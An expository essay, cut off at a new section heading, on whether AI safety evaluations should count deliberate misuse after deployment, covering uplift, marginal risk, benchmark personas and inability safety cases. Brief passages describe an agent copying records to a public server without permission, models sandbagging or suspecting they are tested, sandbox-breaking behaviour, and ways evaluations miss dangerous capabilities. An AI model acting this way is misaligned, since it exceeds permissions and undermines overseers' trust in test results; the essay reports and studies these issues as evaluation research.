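# Whether AI safety evaluations should include misuse after deployment

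## What misuse is, and what a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation is a test, or usually a set of tests, of whether an AI system is likely to cause harm. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and governments, universities and outside companies run their own. Many of the tests check how the system treats ordinary users, such as whether it gives sound advice, makes things up, or carries out a task as the user meant. A system can do well on all of these and still help someone write a fraudulent email or plan an attack. People disagree about whether this counts against its safety. Some think it does, while others think it is a matter for the police, spam filters, or whoever controls the dangerous materials. Those who would count it also disagree about which wrongdoers a tester should imagine, and about whether to test the bare model, the finished product, or what people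 actually do with it.

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". They exclude accidents and incompetent use because nobody intended the harm in those cases.

A company's customer records could end up on the open internet through misuse, an accident or misalignment. It is misuse if a thief tells an AI agent (a system that can act on a computer as well as produce text) to break into the company's database, then publishes what it finds. This is also intrusive use, a narrower category that covers using AI to enter other people's computers, accounts or data without permission. It is an accident if an employee asks the agent to share a folder with a colleague but picks the wrong setting and makes the folder public. Or an employee might ask the agent to finish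 a slow backup by evening, and the agent might copy the records to a public server without anyone's permission because the transfer is faster. This is usually called misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that neither its developer nor its user intended.

Customers are equally badly off whether an agent malfunctions or a thief uses it to steal from them, but a tester would have to look for different things in each case. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended. The thief's agent had no defect, and training it to follow instructions more faithfully would have made it better at stealing.

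### Why people argue over the word

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses "misuse" more broadly than Anderljung and Hazell do. It includes unintended harm, such as when a language model with gaps in its training data gives wrong medical advice to a user who relies on it. Anderljung and Hazell's definition excludes this case. The paper assigns accidental harm to "safety" and deliberate exploitation to "security", and describes a kind of misuse under each. If safety by definition concerns accidents and security concerns attackers, then a test of what a criminal can get out of a chatbot is excluded from safety evaluations by definition alone, without any argument about whether it belongs there.

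Other people draw the border elsewhere. The first International AI Safety Report, the work of 96 experts, counts malicious use as one of its three groups of risk, beside malfunctions and "systemic" risks such as disruption of the labour market. As *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) summarises it, the malicious group takes in fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyber offence, and biological and chemical attacks. Lawyers have a wider term again, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside a product's intended purpose that one can expect from predictable human behaviour, malicious or not. (The intended use is whatever the provider says the system is for.)

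Even with the definition fixed, someone has to decide what counts as harm. Anderljung and Hazell concede that this makes misuse an "undeniably contentious and political concept". One of their examples is the Chinese government's use of face and voice recognition in persecuting the Uyghurs, which the officials responsible would presumably call public security. They also cite a September 2022 letter in which the US congresswoman Anna Eshoo called for an investigation of Stable Diffusion, an image generator then a month old. She listed both violent imagery and copyright violation as harms, and many people would accept the first but dispute the second. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, a request hardly anyone would call misuse.

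Anderljung and Hazell avoid the problem by considering only cases that large parts of society would see as harmful. Any tester must also choose which cases to count as misuse, and the score depends on that choice.

### What a tester can test

The model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with its filters, monitoring, tools, interface and access rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on this distinction in the constitution it published in January 2026 to describe how it wants them to behave. Anthropic writes that Claude need not act as if it were the last line of defence against misuse, because Anthropic and the businesses that build on Claude can have their own safeguards. A test of the model alone may therefore understate how well the system resists misuse.

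A safety evaluation may also overstate how much protection remains after a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the network. Once the weights are published, anyone can run the model privately, without filters or monitoring, and can alter it. The developer also can't undo the release. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, treats open-weight release as the severe case.

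*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) sorts most current safety testing into capability evaluations, which show what a model can do, and propensity evaluations, which show how it tends to behave. In a capability evaluation, the tester tries to get the model's best performance, and so often uses a version that does not refuse (pre-mitigation testing). For example, Zhang describes a set of 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, on the know-how needed to work in a virology laboratory. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not whether the released product would share it. In a propensity evaluation, the tester gives ordinary instructions, or none in particular, and looks for tendencies such as flattery, deception or bias.

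A safeguard evaluation measures how well refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules stop misuse, so it has to test the model with those protections in place (post-mitigation testing). Kempermann and colleagues classify guardrail tests under capability, but a model's capability doesn't determine how well its safeguards work. A model that knows a great deal of virology may have filters that block all of it, while one that knows very little may not refuse any requests.

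In *NLG Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers have tested text-generating systems since 1990, Reiter (2026) notes that performance tests usually measure the average case, for which a representative sample is enough. Safety evaluations are concerned with the worst case and with behaviour under attack. Reiter considers a medical system unacceptable if it gives good answers 99.9% of the time and harmful ones the other 0.1%. A sample of typical questions might easily miss those harmful answers, but an attacker will look for them. Developers sometimes gather their evaluation results into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

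### The parts of a misuse scenario

To test for misuse, a tester has to imagine a scenario with a threat actor (a person or group with a given skill, budget and so on), a harmful aim, access to the AI system, and the help the actor seeks from it. The scenario also needs a baseline, which is what the actor could manage without the system.

Published scenarios give the least detail about the actor. Zhang proposes to describe actors by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. He then collected every description of the actors that twelve AI developers were worried about for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, using their safety policies as they stood in April 2026. The company Magic had the most specific description for cyberattacks: a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1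 million of computing. Amazon's policy on weapons mentions only someone who is not a subject-matter expert. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actors. Testers need this detail to decide how many attempts to allow. Whether to count a success in any of 5 tries or in any of 100 depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has, which a phrase like "low-skilled actor" doesn't specify.

Access can mean a chat window, a programming interface or a private copy of the weights, and an attacker can do more with some of these than with others. The attacker may want a fact, a plan, a piece of code, or an action that the system carries out itself, but this help is rarely all they need. Someone with a design for a toxin still needs the ingredients and a way to make it, and someone with a thousand AI-written political posts still needs accounts that look real. Anderljung and Hazell describe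 a "Misuse Chain" in which an actor acquires AI and other capabilities, then carries out the misuse, which causes harm, after which others respond. A test of the AI's contribution covers only one link in this chain.

The baseline determines how much of a result can be attributed to the AI. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the AI system than with the other tools they have, and testers measure it by comparing a group that has the system with a group that doesn't. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with ordinary internet search. A ratio alone can mislead, since rises from 2% to 8% and from 20% to 80% are both fourfold. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. A model might give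 large uplift over a search engine but add almost no marginal risk if an equally capable model is already free to download. Zhang warns that such comparisons need shared baselines, which are often hard to establish.

### One question, four askers

People surely ask chatbots which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A parent might ask while deciding what to keep under the sink, and a person at risk of self-harm might ask too. A third person might ask and add that he wants to hurt his flatmate. A fourth might have the same intent but not mention it, and word the question just as the parent did.

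Anthropic works through nearly this case in its constitution by imagining that 1,000 users send the message. Most of them are probably curious or asking for safety reasons, the information is easy to find, and the few who mean harm gain little from it. So Claude can probably say which products not to combine, and why. Anthropic wants Claude to hesitate more if the user asks for step-by-step instructions for making a dangerous gas, and to refuse if the user says they mean harm. Since Claude typically can't verify what people say about themselves, Anthropic thinks of each answer as a policy towards everyone who might plausibly send the same message. In effect, this means multiplying the share of users who mean harm by the harm the answer would add, then comparing the result with the benefit to everyone else. Claude should then refuse some requests even if only one user in a million means harm,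 and answer others even if most users do.

A capability evaluation involves none of the four people. It shows whether the model knows the chemistry, and as manufacturers print the warnings on the bottle, a tester worried about serious harm would hardly bother. For the other kinds of test the asker matters:

| Asker | Propensity evaluation (ordinary use) | Safeguard evaluation, plain prompts | Safeguard evaluation, adversarial prompts |
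| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | Included | Only as a check for needless refusals | Left out |
| Person at risk of self-harm | Included if the tester supplies the person's circumstances | Included if self-harm is on the list of hazards | Usually left out |
| Person who states a harmful aim | Usually left out | Included | Included as a point of comparison |
| Person who hides the aim | Looks the same as the parent | Looks the same as the parent | Included, if the testers thought of this disguise |

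The definitions of misuse are a poor fit for users at risk of harming themselves. Taken literally, "intentional use to achieve harmful outcomes" covers someone who means to harm himself, but evaluators generally treat this as a question of protecting a vulnerable user. Ordinary use can also be riskier for some users than for others. Kempermann and colleagues had an AI judge rate the safety of three leading chatbots' answers to common health and money questions, none of which involved misuse. On a seven-point scale, the judge rated the answers about 5, or safe, when it was told nothing about the user. It rated the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. The rating fell for all three chatbots and in both subjects, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers did not check the judge against human raters on any large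 scale.

A test that uses only single messages cannot distinguish a person who hides their aim from the parent, because both send the same message. Some testers try to account for such people by testing adversarial use, in which a person deliberately tries to defeat the safeguards, and comparing the results with those for plain prompts. The drop in the rate of safe responses is called the Resilience Gap. But a person who simply asks the parent's question has not defeated any safeguards, and the only sign of their aim may be in what they ask later.

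### An early attempt to fix the scope

Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, had to decide which of these people to include. MLCommons is a consortium of industry and academic researchers best known for speed tests of AI hardware and software, and the benchmark was a trial version with 43,090 prompts. They wrote it around three personas, or semi-fictional users:

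- a typical adult, who has no wish to provoke an unsafe answer but may stumble into one;
- a malicious adult, who is willing to hurt others, knows little about how to do it and so asks basic questions;
- an adult at risk of harm, which in this version meant suicide and self-harm only, and who also asks basic questions.

The malicious and at-risk personas both have minimal understanding of how to get past a model's safety measures, and neither tries to. The benchmark therefore covers the parent, the person at risk and the man who threatens his flatmate, but not a skilled deceiver. Vidgen and colleagues left skilled deceivers to future work, along with bystanders and victims' relatives.

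"Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons" acknowledges that its division of users into typical, vulnerable and malicious personas is rough. It says that these labels are contested, that few people fit only one, and that a prompt does not always reveal what its author wants. Because people's values differ, the benchmark covers hazards that are widely recognised as crimes or that carry heightened risk to society or to individuals. It has thirteen hazard categories, seven of them with tests. The paper does not judge a model's safety "in general". Each result applies only to a given system, these personas and a given use, which here is an adult in Western Europe or North America chatting in English with a general assistant.

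Some of their omissions affect how a score should be read. The "systems under test" had no added guardrails or filters, so Vidgen and colleagues were testing models, in the terms used above. They also did not count needless refusals, so a chatbot that turned the parent away would not have scored lower. They told readers not to use this version to assess real systems.

### When deployment begins

Deployment-time misuse happens after release, but testers mostly simulate it beforehand, with invented users and aims. Anderljung and Hazell want developers to make such assessments but expect them to be incomplete, since the uses of a large model are hard to foresee. Reiter thinks safety evaluation will almost certainly also require monitoring deployed systems. Such monitoring is mostly impossible for open-weight models, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies.

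The start of deployment is also unclear. The range of access that Zhang describes begins with systems that a company reserves for its own use, well before any customer sees them. An employee or an intruder with an employee's password can misuse such a system, possibly before the filters meant for the public are in place. A tester who considers only outside customers will miss misuse by employees and intruders.

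### Four positions

Some people think an evaluation should test a system for its intended use and leave deliberate abuse to other defences. Others want testers to find the most that a determined attacker could obtain, regardless of what the product normally refuses. A third group would test the deployed system with its safeguards on, because that is what an attacker will face. Others doubt that any simulation can replace evidence from actual use, and want misuse measured there.

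## The view that evaluations should test intended use and leave misuse to other defences

Much of the case for this view comes from *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that nobody can tell from a model alone whether it is safe from misuse, because that depends mostly on what people do with its output. Safety engineers have made a similar argument about general-purpose models, based on how their field approves cars and aircraft. Other researchers complain that tests built around attackers miss the harm chatbots do to people who only want advice. Together these arguments suggest that misuse should count for little in judging a model, although none of these writers asks testers to ignore it altogether.

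### The argument from context

Narayanan and Kapoor argue, roughly, that the harm an output does depends on who uses it and for what, and that the model often has no information about either, since anyone with a bad purpose can leave it out of the request. They conclude that the model can't reliably separate bad requests from good ones, so a developer who trains it to refuse the bad ones will let some through and also turn away people who meant no harm.

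Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might say that a project deadline is urgent and that the recipient needs to open a file, as honest emails often do. Only the link or file is malicious, and the fraudster doesn't need to show it to the model. In small tests, they found that language models could use public information about a person to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to them. They argue that a developer could prevent this only by making the model refuse to write emails at all, which would also stop people in marketing from using it.

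The fraudster in this example has not defeated any safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might eventually block the tricks that get models to break their rules, but someone who asks for an ordinary email doesn't need a trick. A propagandist wouldn't need one either, even if the model never wrote anything false. He could ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading framing himself. This might even work better than lying, since Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is about bioengineering in general, so developers would have to make a model refuse the whole subject to guarantee that it didn't help him.

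They use "misuse" broadly enough to include students cheating on their homework, which a model also can't detect from the question. But they apply the argument less strongly to some other things that people call AI safety. They think it makes sense to study the model itself when the concern is that people rely too heavily on it for legal or medical advice. This is close to the view that evaluations should test intended use and leave misuse to other defences.

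Narayanan and Kapoor also make exceptions for some kinds of misuse. AI-generated sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another exception. The essay at first also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the subject consented. The developer can only have it refuse to make intimate images of anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction, but said that a blanket refusal was still worthwhile here, whereas a refusal to write any emails would be hard to justify.

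This correction, which they put in a footnote, weakens the main argument quite a lot. A model can usefully refuse requests without knowing their context, as long as innocent users don't lose much. Whether to build a defence into the model therefore depends on how much those users would lose, which surely varies between kinds of misuse. For example, few people would miss detailed help with growing a dangerous virus, but almost everyone would miss help with emails.

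### Where the defences would go

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's four recommendations is to put most defences against misuse outside the model, at the point where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for instance, work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

They also want developers and regulators to assess marginal risk, using a framework for open models that they had recently written with a large group of researchers. The framework takes into account existing defences, including those outside the model. Under this framework, open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but substantial risk in the creation of intimate images without consent. The framework therefore does not favour open or closed release in general. One possible advantage of closed models is that the company can monitor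 accounts and review past activity for signs of malicious use.

Their third recommendation is that red teams, testers who play the part of attackers, should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They think it is pointless to ask whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. For example, a model might become able to run a whole cyberattack, from searching social media for a target to writing the email, taking over the account, copying the data and hiding the traces. Network defenders would need to know as soon as possible.

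Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead this work, because developers have a reason not to look too hard. A developer that finds its model giving out a dangerous fact can train it not to. But if it finds that the model is a good hacking tool, and training can't fix this, it has to admit that it is knowingly releasing one. They think outsiders can be biased too, and note that until shortly before they wrote, a few effective altruism organisations had funded the groups behind much of the evidence on biological risk.

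So an evaluator who followed these recommendations would still test extensively for misuse. The results would go to people who run email filters or patch software, and would count for less in judging whether the model is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since kept to this position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they grant that training models to behave well has reduced harmful and biased output and can deter casual wrongdoers. They reject giving models more information about users to help them judge intent, because this would violate the security principle that a program should have access only to what it needs, and would give thieves a new way to get at personal data. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they compare resilience, which spreads defences across society, with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI from people who would misuse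 it. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, but warn that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience may be forced into restrictions that are more onerous and less effective.

The blog Educated Guesswork reaches much the same conclusion from a different premise. It argues that developers can't practically stop sophisticated users, who can always turn to an open model, so society has to manage the effects of misuse instead. However, it warns that nobody can reliably detect much of the malicious content that AI produces, and that this content spreads through the same channels as everything else. That makes outside defences harder to rely on. An email scanner can check where a link leads, but a faked video may contain nothing comparable to check.

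Narayanan and Kapoor admit that defences outside the model place a heavy burden on the rest of society. Everyone now has to learn, for example, that a realistic video may not be real. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers, who profit from the good uses of their models, have a moral duty to take on some of this burden, but they see no legal way to make developers do so.

### Safety within an operating domain

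Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objects to general safety tests for a different reason. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) borrows the idea of an operational design domain from automated driving, where it means a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work properly. A car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so a claim that the car is safe means little until someone states the conditions. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

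A general-purpose model has no defined domain of use. People can use it for so many things, each with its own risks, that Khlaaf considers a general assessment of its safety intractable. She proposes that assessors define a domain by stating what the application is, who uses it, whom it affects, where someone could attack it, which groups it might harm unfairly and what assets need protection. They would then assess the risks of each intended use separately. If a hospital used a model to take notes and a bank used the same model to answer customers, each use would need its own assessment, and a score on a general list of dangerous questions would be of little help in either.

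McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), safety engineers at the University of York, distinguish between "downstream" and "upstream" safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Downstream safety is the assessment of a system in its context of use. Upstream safety covers worries that don't depend on any one application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb or evade human control. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* states the downstream view most plainly, describing safety as a property of the whole system that is inherently sensitive to context. This approach can also cover general-purpose models. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) proposes building safety cases for them with the same attention to context and to keeping precautions in proportion to risk.

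In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) go further than Khlaaf did alone. They argue that concerns about how people might broadly misuse a model are not safety hazards in the engineering sense, and are not new, since nuclear technology and ordinary software raised them too. They object to AI companies offering tests of dangerous capabilities in place of traditional safety assessments, especially for military systems.

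Khlaaf and Myers West also object that AI companies make safety claims without numerical limits on risk. In established practice, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, through regulators and elected representatives, and engineers then show that a system stays below that level. One common scale grades a safety function by how often it may fail when needed, from at most one time in 10 at the lowest grade to at most one in 10,000 at the highest. AI companies claim, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but don't say how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the claim to be false. Khlaaf and Myers West think this leaves the companies to decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

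These are good reasons to distrust any claim that a general-purpose model is simply "safe", but weaker reasons to leave misuse out of the assessment. Khlaaf says that assessors can treat a threat from an attacker as one type of hazard, and that a safety assessment can often include the analysis of such threats. Her domains also have to include a description of the users, and the users of a chatbot open to anyone will include some criminals. An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute finds much of Narayanan and Kapoor's critique compelling, but still holds that designers should account for foreseeable uses even when they have prohibited them. It points out that carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their cars.

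A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a car with a metal rod that meets a safety standard would be just as safe if nobody had written the standard, although using the rod would then have been unwise. The analogy also bears on Khlaaf's argument, since a model may be just as dangerous when nobody has defined the domain against which to judge it, although the danger is then harder to assess.

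### Harm to people who mean no harm

Another argument for testing intended use is that it has been neglected. Millions of people ask chatbots about their health and money, and Kempermann and colleagues argue that current safety tests largely miss the harm this can do. They propose measuring "user welfare safety", meaning how safe a model's advice is for a particular person who acts on it. The drop in ratings they found for highly vulnerable users came from the first of two experiments, and how far it supports the argument depends on the details.

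The researchers collected 1,452 Reddit posts about health and 1,248 about money, then used language models to pick out requests for advice and turn them into general questions. They kept 48 questions on eight themes, such as managing debt and owning a home. Professionals in health care and finance invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and described each with 14 facts, such as income and debt. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. The AI judge rated each answer on how likely and how severe any harm would be and on whether it contained adequate warnings, first for a generic user and then for a particular client.

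For clients of low vulnerability, the answers scored 5 or 6, so the generic rating of 5 was, if anything, slightly too low. For clients of medium vulnerability, the health answers fell to 4 while the financial answers stayed about the same. Answers in both subjects fell to 3 only for the most vulnerable clients. A test based on an average user would therefore be about right for many people but would rate the answers too highly for the most vulnerable.

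A chatbot might give better advice if people told it more about themselves, so the second experiment added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. Kempermann and colleagues asked 100 regular chatbot users per theme which facts they would be likely to mention, and 10 professionals per theme which facts mattered most for safe advice. The two groups mostly chose the same facts, and following one group's order rather than the other's made no significant difference. The extra facts raised the ratings for the most vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the ratings for a generic user. However, the researchers relied on what people said they would disclose, and real users may behave differently in a long conversation.

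AI systems can also cause harm without a wrongdoer when they are not giving advice. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) describes a hiring system that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. The employer used it without meaningful oversight, and no test for malicious users would have found the bias, which the system had learned from past hiring decisions.

But none of this shows that evaluators should drop misuse. Kempermann and colleagues call the existing tests an essential but insufficient foundation, and want to add to them. To argue that evaluators should exclude misuse because they neglect ordinary users, someone would also have to show that misuse tests take money or attention that would otherwise go to ordinary users, and that ordinary users need it more. Their study did not examine this.

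Their results also suggest that intended use may not be easier to test than misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say a model can't judge a request without knowing what the person will do with the answer. Kempermann and colleagues found that a judge can't properly rate even honest advice without knowing who will follow it. If missing context were a reason to leave misuse out of a model's evaluation, it would also be a reason to leave out much ordinary use.

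### Refusing a request and measuring a capability

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied to the 2024 essay within a couple of months. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (O'Keefe, 2024) agrees with a number of the essay's points but rejects its general claim. He argues that some safety measures make sense in the model, and others in the system around it or in the setting where people use it. He also argues that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out one or the other don't help.

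The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that safety is not a model property "with a few exceptions", and said they did not think red teaming or training models to refuse was useless. They and O'Keefe disagree about how common the exceptions are. A reader who commented on the essay at AI as Normal Technology, their newsletter, argued that it confuses the claim that a model's properties are not enough to ensure safety with the claim that they cannot make the model unsafe. The phishing example supports the first claim, but it doesn't show whether some other ability, such as finding unknown flaws in software, would make a model dangerous to release.

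The argument from context also applies only to some kinds of test. It explains why a model will sometimes help people it should have refused, which matters for safeguard evaluations. But a tester who wants to know whether a model can plan a break-in can use a version that doesn't refuse, tell it the purpose of the request, and see how far it gets. The model's ignorance of what real users want doesn't affect this result. Narayanan and Kapoor need such tests too, because without them red teams could not give early warning and nobody could estimate marginal risk.

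Proponents of this view would presumably reply that a dangerous capability doesn't settle whether to release a model, because other defences may be good enough. That seems right for phishing, where companies have spent a couple of decades improving their filters. For a pathogen, the defences are less direct. They would include control over laboratory materials and, as another reader of AI as Normal Technology suggested, better ventilation in buildings and better preparation for pandemics. These would be worth having even without AI, but someone has to put them in place before the model is released. If the evaluation left out the dangerous capability, nobody would have a reason to delay the release until that was done.

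Marginal risk has a similar weakness. A third reader objected that a company shouldn't excuse a danger just because people can already find the same help on the internet, since the company may have good reasons to hold its own product to a higher standard. The baseline also changes with each release, so if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release will have a low marginal risk, but the total could still become large.

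### Biology and hacking since 2024

Some of the essay's claims were about the state of technology in early 2024. On biology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about making pathogens was already easy to find, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells in a laboratory and spreading the pathogen. They praised OpenAI for comparing its model with the internet in a study of biological threats, but said it measured only access to information and so did not address the real question. Kapoor later co-wrote a paper with Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) that calls for evaluations to target biological risk more precisely and produce valid findings.

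The premise now looks less secure. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic was mainly worried about biological weapons. Its statement covered making and deploying them, the steps the essay had considered hard. However, failing to rule out this help does not show that the model provides it, and the biosecurity trial with novices measured knowledge, not laboratory work.

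The change is clearer in hacking. The 2024 framework found that open models added little risk in the search for software vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the think tank CSIS, says that Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. Mythos is not an open model, so this doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding, but other models may soon catch up. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. It warns that defenders may not keep pace with attackers, who have stronger incentives and fewer obstacles to automating their work.

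This weakens the 2024 estimate of marginal risk more than it weakens the recommendations that came with it. Narayanan and Kapoor had named automated cyberattacks as the sort of capability that red teams should watch for, and outside defences become more urgent if attackers are about to get better tools. But defenders have perhaps a few months to prepare, and they can use that time only if someone has already measured what attackers can do with the model.

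## The view that evaluations should measure the most a determined attacker could obtain

Supporters of worst-case testing want evaluators to begin by measuring how much a model could help a skilled attacker, assuming that no filter stops them. They are mostly concerned with very severe harms, such as an epidemic or an attack on a power grid, and they worry that safeguards will be missing when such an attacker appears.

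Safeguards can be missing for ordinary reasons. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Thieves who copied a model's weights would face no filters. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that late in 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. By then it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Some developers publish their models' weights and can't take them back.

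A company may also sell one model with two levels of protection. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model. Fable, which is widely available, blocks high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research. Organisations that pass a vetting programme can use Mythos, which has looser limits. A test of Fable's refusals would reveal little about what an intruder could do with a vetted customer's account.

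### The 2023 proposal

The idea goes back largely to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. Developers were already testing models for bias, truthfulness and toxic language. Shevlane and colleagues wanted them to test also for much larger harms, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which might come from people misusing a model or from the model's own misalignment.

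The 2023 paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, weapons acquisition, political strategy and long-term planning. A model doesn't need every skill an attack requires, since the user may supply some and hire people for others.

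Shevlane and colleagues also argued that a model with dangerous capabilities could pose a risk even in a setting that looks harmless, whereas the draft EU AI Act of the time singled out "high-risk" applications. For example, a shop's chatbot could run on a model that can plan a cyberattack. This is a reason to assess a model outside its domain of use as well, which Khlaaf would not do.

Most large developers have since adopted some version of the idea. After a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it became normal for them to publish policies committing them to particular safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Nearly all the policies Zhang examined set such levels for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

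### The inability argument

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm. It explains how a developer can use these tests to argue that a model is safe to release. If the model lacks an ability that some kind of misuse requires, nobody can misuse it in that way, and the developer doesn't need costly safeguards against it. The paper calls this argument an inability safety case.

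The developer first works out how attackers might cause severe harm and how capable a model would have to be to help them significantly. It then chooses proxy tasks that are safe to run but require much the same skills as the harmful ones, and its testers try hard to get the model to perform them. If the model still fails, the developer has evidence that the model can't yet give attackers significant help.

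*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to cyberattacks. In its main scenario, a person with some technical knowledge but no expertise wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure software. The developer has to show that the model would not make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. Goemans and colleagues would start with the least demanding attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

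The argument assumes that attackers will get no more out of the model than the testers did, and that the testers got less than the harm requires. If both assumptions are true, attackers can't get enough to cause the harm, but a developer can be wrong about either.

### How the argument can fail

Testers may choose poor proxies. Nobody can ethically have an amateur try to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, so a tester might instead give the model a multiple-choice exam on making pathogens. If the exam covers the wrong knowledge, a model could fail it and still be useful in a laboratory. Goemans and colleagues warn that developers under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly. Tests of separate skills also may not measure what the model can do when it combines them. To know what score would be worrying, testers need to know how well attackers do without the model,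 but volunteers in an experiment don't have an attacker's motives or constraints.

Proxy tasks cannot cover attacks that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers watch for new kinds of attack after release and take the model offline if one is serious. So even in their template, the inability argument applies only to known attacks.

Testers may also miss abilities that the model has, because its performance depends heavily on its tools and instructions. Shah and colleagues cite researchers who improved results on one cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times by changing these. Testers can always try something else, and Shah and colleagues leave open how much trying is enough. They think that trying harder than any attacker would is probably too cautious and a poor use of effort. It might also be impossible if the attacker is a state, which may have a private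 collection of software flaws to train a model on.

A model might even do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models were very unlikely to be able to do this. The possibility is harder to dismiss now. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. This is not evidence of sandbagging, but Anthropic says it makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

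Even a thorough test can be out of date a few months later. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason in steps made it much more capable. Attackers might also combine an old model with newer ones. Developers can allow for such gains by setting a warning level below the real danger threshold, so that a model that reaches the warning level should still be some months, or some further training, away from the threshold.

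Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false, although they admit that a developer would be surer of some than of others. These doubts add up. If a developer is 90% sure of each of three independent claims (that its proxies are good, that its testers tried hard enough, and that nothing will improve the model later), it can be only about 73% sure that all three are true.

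If a model can't solve beginners' exercises, better tools will hardly make it dangerous, but if it comes close to the threshold, any of these errors could lead evaluators to miss that it is dangerous. Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous, but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next level of capability might soon be difficult or impossible.

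### OpenAI's thresholds

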